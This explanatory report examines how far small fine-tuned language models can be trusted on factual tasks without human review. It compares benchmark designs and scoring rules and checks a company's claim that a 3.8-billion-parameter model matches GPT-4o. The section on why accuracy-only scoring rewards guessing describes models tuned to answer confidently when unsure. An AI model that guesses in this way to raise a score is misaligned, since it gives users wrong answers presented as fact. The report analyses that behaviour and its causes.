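# Reliability of small fine-tuned models on factual tasks without human checking

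## What small fine-tuned models are and what counts as a factual task

A small language model is a text-generating program with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine which words the program produces for a given input. The largest openly published models have more than a trillion. Many developers publish the parameters of their small models ("open weights"), so anyone can download a model, run it on their own machine and train it further. Fine-tuning is this further training, on a smaller, chosen set of data or rewards. Teams that fine-tune a small model often report that it matches a much larger one on a test of factual accuracy. Anyone who wants to use the model then has to decide whether to release its answers without a person checking them.

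The range of 1 to 10 billion parameters is a convention, and papers differ on it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) uses 1 to 8 billion, while *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) uses roughly 100 million to 5 billion.

Descriptions of fine-tuning often use four terms. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on questions paired with the answers it should give. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question and makes the one marked as better more probable. Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers, scores each with a reward, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more frequent.

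Practitioners combine LoRA with the other three methods because LoRA concerns which numbers change, while the others concern what drives the change. Paramkusham trained adapters for three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card, and each adapter held 0.24 to 0.41% of the total parameters. The models' developers had already fine-tuned all three, as is the case for most downloadable chat models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a family of open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters with rewards based on human feedback, running code and mathematics problems with known solutions.

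People choose small models mostly for practical reasons. Karmakar and Chatterjee name running cost, delay and privacy. Paramkusham puts the running cost at a tenth to a hundredth of a frontier model's, though the study did not measure cost. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 takes up 8 gigabytes of memory, or 2.6 after compression to 4 bits per parameter, while the uncompressed 27-billion version takes up 54. Google DeepMind designed the family for phones, laptops and high-end graphics cards, where a patient's record or a client's contract need not leave the owner's hardware. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) describes a research system, built on compact models, that searches for scholarly papers and answers questions from them with citations.

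### Closed-book and grounded tasks

In a closed-book task, the model must answer a factual question from what it learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). In a grounded task, the user supplies a document and the model must answer only from that document, as when someone pastes in a lease and asks for the notice period.

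The distinction also changes what counts as an error. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the supplied document. If a model is asked for the notice period in a lease that contains none and gives the statutory period, it has hallucinated, even if that period is legally correct.

Small models do much worse on closed-book tasks than on grounded ones. Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 3 models on SimpleQA, a set of short closed-book questions, and on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. The comparison is Gemini 2.0 Pro, a large model from the same period.

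| Model | SimpleQA (closed-book) | FACTS Grounding (grounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 2.2 | 36.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 6.3 | 75.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3 | 82.8 |

By its developer's own figures, the 4-billion-parameter model reaches about 85% of the large model's grounded score but 9% of its closed-book score. To answer the Boardwalk question, a model must have the name Oasis stored in its parameters. For the lease, the answer is already in the input, so the model needs only the general skill of finding and restating it. The results for the 1-billion version show that this skill also requires a minimum model size.

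Other evidence on grounded tasks is less favorable to small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters by giving them a passage containing the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had failed without the passage, or about 21% if wordy and partial matches count. On questions it had answered correctly without the passage, adding the passage cut its accuracy from 100% to 58.4%.

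The test design probably explains part of this. Pandey searched a 2% sample of English Wikipedia for passages containing the answer's wording and found one for three quarters of the questions. Because the sample was so small, many of those passages may mention the right name or year without answering the question. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages left the results almost unchanged, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The models also ran in 4-bit form and weren't specially trained to work with documents. In *NanoKnow* (2026), where the passages came from the models' own training data, every model did much better when given a passage that contained the answer, and the smaller models had the largest relative gains on average.

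So the grounded score in the table is believable for a clean, relevant document, but much less so for a large set of search results. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* supports this. Longer and noisier input hurt smaller models disproportionately, while fine-tuning made them more robust to partly irrelevant text.

### Why size limits stored facts

The usual estimate is that a model can store close to 2 bits of information per parameter, where one bit is one yes-or-no choice. It comes from *Physics of Language Models*, in which Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people. They drew each birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random so that no pattern could help a model guess, which let them count the information exactly. A birth date drawn from 67,200 possibilities carries log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits, and the five attributes together carry about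 47. They trained models from scratch on these biographies, used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must hold, and divided by its number of parameters. The result held across model sizes and designs, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 3.8 billion parameters could hold 7.6 billion bits of knowledge, and one with 70 billion parameters could hold 140 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge. The smaller model could hold a little over half that figure, and the larger one ten times that figure.

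Later estimates differ, largely because they measure different things. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter in *How much do language models memorize?* by measuring how much a model helps to compress random strings, which is different from answering a factual question. Their models also had at most about 7 million parameters. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave 0.78 bits per parameter.

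The newest estimate, from *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026), is 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the larger datasets when all parameters are counted. This is about the same as the 2024 figure, though the datasets held at most 49,920 artificial facts. The paper also found that capacity grows exponentially with the width of the network, which seems to conflict with a fixed ratio. But that result excludes the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for every word or name and made up 99% of the parameters in the largest test.

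| Estimate | Bits per parameter | 3.8 billion parameters (billion bits) | 70 billion parameters (billion bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 7.6 | 140 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 3.8 | 70 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 2.7 | 49 |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 13.7 | 252 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.78 | 3.0 | 55 |
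| Basareh and colleagues, artificial facts | 2.04–2.19 | 7.8–8.3 | 143–153 |

All of these are upper limits, and real models fall well below them. By the 2-bit rule, a 27-billion-parameter model has room for Wikipedia several times over. Yet Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 Wikipedia facts and found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had not stored 23% of them, and the 1-billion-parameter version had not stored 85%. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original text that came before it. Rare facts do not come up 1,000 times in training, and the same parameters must also store other text. The two models differ in training as well as size, since Google DeepMind trained the larger one on seven times as much text.

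A model may store a fact and still fail to produce it. Calderon and colleagues asked about each fact in two phrasings and from both directions (which band played there first, and where the band first played). As the Gemma models grew, a rising share of their errors involved facts they had stored but could not produce. At the peak, these failures covered 40% of all facts, or 33% when a prompt had the model reason before answering. A scaffold is a fixed prompt that makes a model go through set steps before it answers. These failures are an argument for fine-tuning, because training that improves access to stored facts can raise accuracy without adding new ones. Such training can help least in the smallest models, which have not stored most of the facts.

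An adapter can add only a limited amount of factual information to a model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits memorized per adapter parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. At that rate, the largest of Paramkusham's adapters, with 6.4 million parameters, would hold about 13 million bits. Its physical limit, if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, would be about 100 million bits. That is a small fraction of the billions of bits by which the capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model exceeds that of a 3.8-billion-parameter one.

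Newer small models have not closed the gap either. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 closed-book questions to open models and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, going from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters adds about 20 points. Across 100 models from 2023 to 2026, release date made no measurable difference at equal size, whereas reasoning skill per parameter has risen quickly. Li concludes that skills can be compressed into fewer parameters but facts cannot. Some of the link between size and score comes from how the questions were chosen, since Li sorted them by which of six reference models could answer them and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. This selection affects the finding about release dates less.

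### Accuracy, coverage and residual error

Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It declines 40, for example by replying that the answer is not known (this is abstention), and answers 60, of which 45 are right and 15 wrong. Three figures describe the result:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly: 45 of 100, or 45%.
- Coverage is the share of questions answered at all: 60 of 100, or 60%.
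- Attempted accuracy is the share of correct answers among those given: 45 of 60, or 75%.

Accuracy is the product of the other two (0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45), so it does not show whether a model left the remaining questions unanswered or got them wrong. A second model that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right has higher accuracy, 50%, but gives 50 wrong answers instead of 15. Current tests are so large that people seldom grade them. The grading is usually done by a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, and its mistakes affect all three figures.

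The residual error rate, the share of released answers that are wrong after all checks, matters most to someone deciding whether to use the answers. With no checks, it is 15 of 60, or 25%. Suppose a verifier, a program that checks each answer against evidence, blocks 9 of the 15 wrong answers and none of the right ones. Then 51 answers go out, 6 of them wrong, and the residual error rate falls to about 12%. Coverage also falls to 51%.

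### Degrees of human checking

A person can review every answer before anyone relies on it. In the example, that means 60 reviews per 100 questions. The remaining error rate depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who misses a fifth of the errors and corrects the rest leaves 3 wrong answers in 60, or 5%.

Reviewing a random sample takes far less work than reviewing every answer, but it catches few of the errors. A reviewer who checks one answer in ten will find one or two of the 15 errors on average, and the rest will reach users. The sample is still useful for estimating how often the model is wrong and whether that rate is changing.

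A third arrangement sends only flagged answers to a person. The flag may come from a verifier, the topic of the question, or the model's confidence. A flag based on confidence is only as good as the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. If 20 of the 60 answers are flagged and they include 9 of the 15 errors, a careful reviewer corrects those 9 by checking a third of the answers. The other 6 errors remain, leaving an error rate of 10%.

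The last possibility is that nobody reviews anything. Unchecked use means that no person reviews an answer before someone relies on it, so sampling and flagging also leave most answers unchecked (54 and 40 of the 60 in these examples). Answers checked only by a verifier still count as unchecked, however good the verifier is, because it is not a person. Errors in unreviewed answers matter most in high-stakes use, where a wrong answer can seriously harm someone's health, rights, money or safety. But review removes much of a small model's appeal, because it brings back cost and delay and shows private text to another person. An assistant on a phone usually has no reviewer except the user, who asked because they did not have the answer.

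## Reading a factuality score and what it leaves out

A factuality score is a fraction, and benchmarks differ in what they count in the numerator and denominator. They also differ in what they give the model, who grades the answers, and how they treat questions the model declines to answer. In the results below, "hallucination rate" refers to four different fractions. A reader who wants the residual error rate usually has to calculate it from other figures.

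### Short questions answered from memory

The best-known closed-book test is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. One asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), hired trainers wrote questions with a single, indisputable answer, and OpenAI kept a question only if a second trainer independently gave the same answer. Most questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 answered falsely. Everyday questions are much easier, so a model that fails 90% of the set may do far better on them. After a third trainer answered a sample of 1,000 questions, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the set is faulty.

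The model receives only the question. A judge model compares the reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer counts as incorrect even when it is hedged, as in a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too. OpenAI leaves open whether skill at such short answers carries over to long ones.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. The original contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and a third of all its answers were dates. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, dropped ambiguous questions, corrected reference answers and set an explicit tolerance for numbers. Dropping ambiguous questions and correcting reference answers raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, from 54.0 to 58.4 with no change in the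 model. Removing questions that every leading model answered correctly then lowered it to 55.6. A lead of a point or two on the original set may therefore reflect faulty reference answers.

Both versions combine the three grades into F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. For C correct answers, N questions and M attempted questions, it simplifies to:

F1 = 2C / (N + M)

The model in the earlier example answered 60 of 100 questions and got 45 right, so its F1 is 90/160, or 56%. A model that answers all 100 and gets 50 right has an F1 of 50%. F1 gives some credit for declining, but very little to a weak model. One more guess with probability p of being right adds 2p on average to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 56%, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above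 28%. At an F1 of 7%, which is typical of a small model, a 4% chance is enough.

The research institute Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions in its *SimpleQA Verified* evaluation but reports plain accuracy. Since 27 August 2026, it has told models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asked for their single best guess. When it gave them only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the older scores depended on both a model's stored knowledge and how readily it answered. Models now decline less than 1% of the time on average. The new score is a better measure of stored knowledge, but it doesn't show how a model behaves when it is free to decline. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on the questions, which is a risk with any public test.

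AA-Omniscience, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the opposite instruction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used an automated system to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). If the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partly correct. Three figures follow from the counts:

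- Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model failed to get right. A user needs the share of wrong answers among all the answers the model gave. The table shows this second figure, calculated from published scores and leaving out partly correct answers.

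| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort), September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 73% | 26% |

The first two rows use figures from Jackson and colleagues, and the third uses Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page from early September 2026. Claude 4.5 Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate because it answered less often. When it did answer, it was about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is nearly three times Haiku's, but its answers were less than half as likely to be wrong.

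A model that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models tested in 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's overall ranking score and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%, so the same model would also receive all of that 5%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy from *AA-Omniscience*, leaving 3,000. Most models score lower on the new set, so their scores cannot be compared with earlier ones. A different model leads on each of the three measures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*: Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

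### Answers tied to a document

FACTS Grounding gives the model a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word pieces, roughly 24,000 English words), with an instruction to use only the document. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how three judge models from different companies check whether the reply meets the request and whether the document supports everything in it. A reply has to pass both checks, and the final score averages the three judges' results. A correct fact from outside the document, such as the statutory notice period in the lease example, counts as an error. A refusal or an evasive reply fails the first check and gets no credit.

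The software company Vectara tests summaries. It gives each model an article and a prompt that asks for a concise summary based only on the text, then runs the result through its own detection program, HHEM. Vectara counts any summary with an HHEM score below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a hallucination. The prompt also supplies a sentence for declining. Declined articles drop out of the calculation and appear separately as a lower answer rate:

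Hallucination rate = flagged summaries / summaries written

A summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as a summary with five. Omissions don't lower the score, so a summary that misses the main point can still pass. Short summaries are more likely to pass because they contain fewer statements that could be wrong.

Hallucination rates on Vectara's current leaderboard are much higher than on its first one, which used about 1,000 mostly shorter articles. The new set has more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields including law and medicine. In the launch results, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper and lighter model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. A Vectara score in a model card is therefore of little use if the card doesn't identify the leaderboard.

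The leaderboard's only judge is HHEM, which Vectara sells. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges that trained detectors and judge models both still struggle to identify hallucinations. Changing the judge, or the evidence it is given, can change a score considerably.

### Common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether a model repeats popular errors, such as the claim that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or false belief. In the free-answer version, the model receives only the question, and a person or a trained judge model decides whether the reply contains anything false. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100% for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore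 also scores informativeness.

Many developers report the multiple-choice version instead, because it needs no judge. Software compares the probabilities that the model assigns to true and false answers written in advance. The model cannot decline to answer, and it doesn't have to produce a true answer itself.

A higher TruthfulQA score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model's answers are safe to use unchecked. When the benchmark came out, larger models tended to do worse on it, apparently because they had learned common myths more thoroughly, so a small model can do well with little factual knowledge. Haas and colleagues count it among the older tests that modern models have saturated, meaning that most score too high for it to separate them. The questions have also been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them.

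### Long answers split into claims

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of facts, some right and some wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had models write biographies, split each one into short statements with a single fact apiece, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. People did this first, and the paper then offered an automatic version that uses language models. If S of the T claims have support, the score is the precision:

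P = S / T

A true claim that is missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extends the method to other kinds of text. It extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice, and uses a judge model to compare them with web search results.

Precision alone favours short answers. A model that writes one safe sentence about a person can score 100%. To correct this, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, added a recall term that depends on K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain:

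- R_K = min(1, S / K)
- F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K), or 0 if S = 0

Suppose one model's answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another's makes 30, of which 24 are supported. With K = 20, the short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for an F1@K of 0.40. The long answer has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1@K of 0.89. With K = 5, the short answer scores 1 and the long one stays at 0.89. The ranking depends on K, which the tester chooses. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce for a given kind of question, so adding or removing models can change every model's score.

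The higher F1@K at K = 20 is a poor guide for unchecked use, because the longer answer also contains six unsupported claims. Even when precision is high, many answers can contain at least one unsupported claim. At 95% precision, an answer with 30 claims contains 1.5 unsupported ones on average. If errors were independent, only about 21% of such answers would have none. In practice, errors probably cluster in particular answers, so the share of answers without any is likely to be higher.

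The unit of counting also helps explain why published error rates differ so widely. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 0.6% to 5.7% on long-answer tests for five of its models with web browsing on. Without browsing, the same five models gave wrong answers to 26% to 75% of SimpleQA questions, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a collection of published results. The low rates are percentages of claims, many of them easy, made by models that could look things up, while the high rates are percentages of questions chosen because earlier models had failed them.

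### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

The treatment of declined questions varies more than any other part of these designs.

| Score | Effect of a wrong answer | Effect of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | No credit | No credit |
| SimpleQA F1 | No credit, and lowers attempted accuracy | No credit |
| AA-Omniscience index | Minus one point | Zero |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Raises it | Lowers it |
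| FACTS Grounding | Fails | Fails |
| Vectara hallucination rate | Raises it | Left out |
| TruthfulQA, free answers | Untruthful | Truthful |
| FActScore precision | Lowers it | Left out |
| F1@K | Lowers precision | Zero |

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first row describes most mainstream benchmarks and that this is why hallucination persists. Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns initial training, which teaches a model to imitate text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once cannot reliably tell it from a plausible invention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they calculate that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

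The second part explains why later training does not remove the problem. Under plain accuracy, an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average and declining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than declining. Developers who tune their models to climb leaderboards scored this way therefore end up with models that guess.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions name a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average value of answering is then:

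p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering. At 90% it breaks even, and at 80% it loses 1 point on average.

The total score on a test is positive only if attempted accuracy exceeds t. The earlier example model, with 45 right answers and 15 wrong, scores 45 − 135 = −90 at t = 0.9. With the verifier that blocks 9 of its errors, it scores 45 − 54 = −9, still below the 0 it would get by never answering. The AA-Omniscience index deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. This suits settings where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. Anyone planning high-stakes use should recalculate the score with a larger penalty, which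 requires only the counts of right and wrong answers.

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA without browsing, Wizwand lists OpenAI's o4-mini with 24% correct and 75% wrong, and gpt-5-thinking-mini with 22% correct and 26% wrong. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers because gpt-5-thinking-mini declines about half the questions.

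The proposed penalty helps only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. When OpenAI asked its models to state their confidence, they consistently overstated it, and GPT-4o mini was less well calibrated than the larger GPT-4o. A model that claims 95% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will keep answering at t = 0.9 and lose 3 points per answer on average. Plain accuracy is also worth keeping because, if models differ in how readily they decline to answer, a penalised score no longer shows which of them knows more. This is the reason behind Epoch AI's new prompt. For unchecked use, though, the penalised score is closer to what matters.

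### Scores of small open models

Published scores for small open models come from different tests, years and settings, so the scores in the table below are comparable only within the same test. Each group includes a large model.

| Model | Test and setting | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | AA-Omniscience, no tools | September 2026 | Hallucination rate 1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | AA-Omniscience, no tools, maximum effort | September 2026 | Hallucination rate about 73%, accuracy 67% |
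| Gemma 3, 1 billion | SimpleQA | 2025 | 2.2% correct |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | SimpleQA | 2025 | 4.0% correct |
| gpt-oss-20b | SimpleQA, no browsing | 2025 | 6.7% correct, 91.4% wrong |
| OpenAI o3 (large) | SimpleQA, no browsing | 2025 | 54% correct, 46% wrong |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | Hallucination rate 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | 5.4% |
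| Granite 3.0, 8 billion | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | 6.5% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | 6.7%, with 8.5% of articles declined |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | 7.0% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | 7.5% |
| OpenAI o3 (large) | Vectara, first leaderboard | 2025 | 6.8% |

The summary scores come from a table that Vectara has since replaced. Apart from MiniCPM5-1B, the small models date from 2023 to 2025, and most of their developers have released successors. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how the tests behave than for ranking current models. The largest of the small models here is gpt-oss-20b, with about 20 billion parameters.

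In its model card for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the share of all questions answered wrongly, which was 91.4%. AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. By that definition, the same results give 91.4/93.3, or 98%. The model declined less than 2% of the questions, and about 93% of the answers it gave were wrong. OpenAI describes this as expected of a smaller model. A model can be strong in other areas and still do poorly on factual questions. Jackson and colleagues found that the larger gpt-oss-120b did well on a general index of ability and poorly on AA-Omniscience. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the smaller version lacked both knowledge and reliability on the same test.

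The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changes rank more than any other model in the table. On Vectara's first leaderboard it beats o3, with 5.3% of its summaries flagged against 6.8% of o3's. On SimpleQA, o3 answers about 25 times as many questions correctly. The results differ because Vectara's task is grounded in a text the model is given, while SimpleQA is closed-book and requires the model to answer from memory.

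Gemma's lead on summaries doesn't carry over to the other grounded test either. On FACTS Grounding, it scored less than half as high as Gemini 2.0 Pro. Summary length accounts for much of the difference between the two tests' results. Gemma's summaries averaged 58 words and o3's averaged 78, so o3 had more chances to make a mistake. Per 1,000 words of summary, Vectara's figures work out at about 0.92 flagged summaries for Gemma and 0.88 for o3, so Gemma no longer leads. This adjustment is rough because a summary with several errors counts once. FACTS Grounding also requires the reply to answer a specific request, often about a long document, and a very small model probably fails that check more often. Copying a few safe sentences from an article is enough for a good Vectara score, but it seldom answers a question about a contract.

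In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate of any model on AA-Omniscience, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 1 question in 100. A model of its size probably knows few of the answers to these specialised questions, so it must have declined nearly all of them. How far a user could trust the answers it did give depends on how many questions it got right. If it got 5% of the questions right, up to about 16% of its answers were wrong, and if it got only 1% right, up to about half of its answers were wrong.

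## Checking a published claim that a 3.8-billion-parameter model matches GPT-4o

In October 2025 the company Humains.com published *Humains-Junior*, a preprint about a fine-tuned model of the same name. It reports that this model, with 3.8 billion parameters, matches GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, on FACTS Grounding. Humains-Junior scored 72.7% and GPT-4o 73.5%. The preprint gives enough detail to check the claim, including each judge model's verdicts and a stricter test that Humains-Junior fails. According to these details, the two models match only when GPT-4o lacks the prompt Humains-Junior had, and only with one particular panel of judges.

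Humains.com has a commercial interest in the result, which is a reason to check the figures but doesn't make them wrong. Two of the paper's authors, Nissan Yaron and his father Ben-Etzion Yaron, founded the company's parent, Inpris, in 2011, according to ISRAEL21c's *The AI customer-support agents that can think and act like humans*. Numeum's *Humains.com*, an entry in a French trade directory, lists the company's products as autonomous agents for sales, customer care and debt collection.

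### How Humains.com built and tested the model

Humains.com fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, an open model that Microsoft released in August 2024. In 4-bit form, the model takes up about 2 gigabytes and runs on a recent phone, according to the engineering college VIPS. Humains.com trained it on 300 million tokens of customer dialogues from its own live systems, which handle in-car assistance, technical support, sales, debt collection and help for new customers. Larger models answered customers in those systems with the help of a scaffold, so the small model probably learned largely by imitating them. A second, very short round of training with a LoRA adapter taught it to give its own name.

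The scaffold, which the company calls Exoskeleton Reasoning, instructs the model to briefly analyze the question and the document, note any mismatch between them, and then answer only from the document, even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. The prompt includes a worked example in which the document gives London as the capital of France and London is treated as the correct answer.

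Humains.com tested the model on the first 500 of the 860 public FACTS Grounding questions. The three judge models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the question writers were instructed to avoid questions that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably calculate a dose or interpret a contract clause.

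### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test cannot show that two models are equally good. It checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, and if the test set is small enough, they won't rule it out for almost any pair of models. Humains.com's test gave p = 0.72, meaning two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance about 72% of the time.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models are the same, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. The tester first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test then starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least m and checks whether the data contradict it in both directions (hence its name, "two one-sided tests"). The models pass if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies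 between −m and +m. GPT-4o's lead was 0.8 points, with a standard error of 2.0:

0.8 ± 1.645 × 2.0 = −2.5 to 4.1

This interval fits inside a margin of 5 points but not 3, so the models pass at 5 and, as Humains.com acknowledges, fail at 3. Failing at 3 points shows only that 500 questions are too few to rule out a difference that large. With the same observed difference, passing at 3 points would take about 1,100 questions, which is more than the whole public set.

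The result therefore depends on whether 5 points is small enough to ignore. Other studies justify their margin by comparing it with another difference. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human graders typically disagree by more than that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gap between its stronger and weaker models was 30 to 48. For Humains-Junior, 5 points is more than a quarter of the gain over the base model. GPT-4o failed about 265 questions in 1,000, and a model that failed nearly 315 would still fall within the margin. That might be acceptable for an assistant that compares cots, but much less so for one that answers questions about drug interactions.

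Two models can also get equal scores while failing on different questions. Depending on the judge, one model passed and the other failed on 26% to 41% of the 500 questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows that this disagreement rate helps determine how many questions an equivalence test needs. The disagreement also means that anyone who replaces GPT-4o with Humains-Junior can't rely much on their experience of GPT-4o's errors to predict the new model's.

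### What happens without the scaffold

Humains.com ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. It scored the base and fine-tuned models on the 500 questions, with and without the scaffold.

| Model | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (base) | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Humains-Junior (fine-tuned) | 55.0% | 72.7% |

Fine-tuning alone added nothing, and the scaffold alone added 3.5 points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). Together they added 17.7 points. Since the training dialogues came from systems that used the scaffold, the most likely explanation is that the model learned to follow this particular procedure and goes back to its old behavior without it.

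A user who omits the scaffold therefore gets the base model's accuracy, with about 450 failures in 1,000 answers instead of 273. This mistake is easy to make because the first code example in the *Humains-Junior* card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains no system prompt. The advice to use the structured prompt for fewer hallucinations comes much further down.

Humains.com also takes the unchanged 55.0% as proof that no test questions leaked into the training data. It isn't proof, because a model trained on similar questions in the scaffold's format might also improve only when the scaffold was present. The company's paper says the training data included no document-based question-and-answer datasets, but its card lists "document-question-answer triplets". If the card is right, some of the gain may come from training on this type of task, even if the training data contained none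 of the test questions.

### Giving GPT-4o the same scaffold

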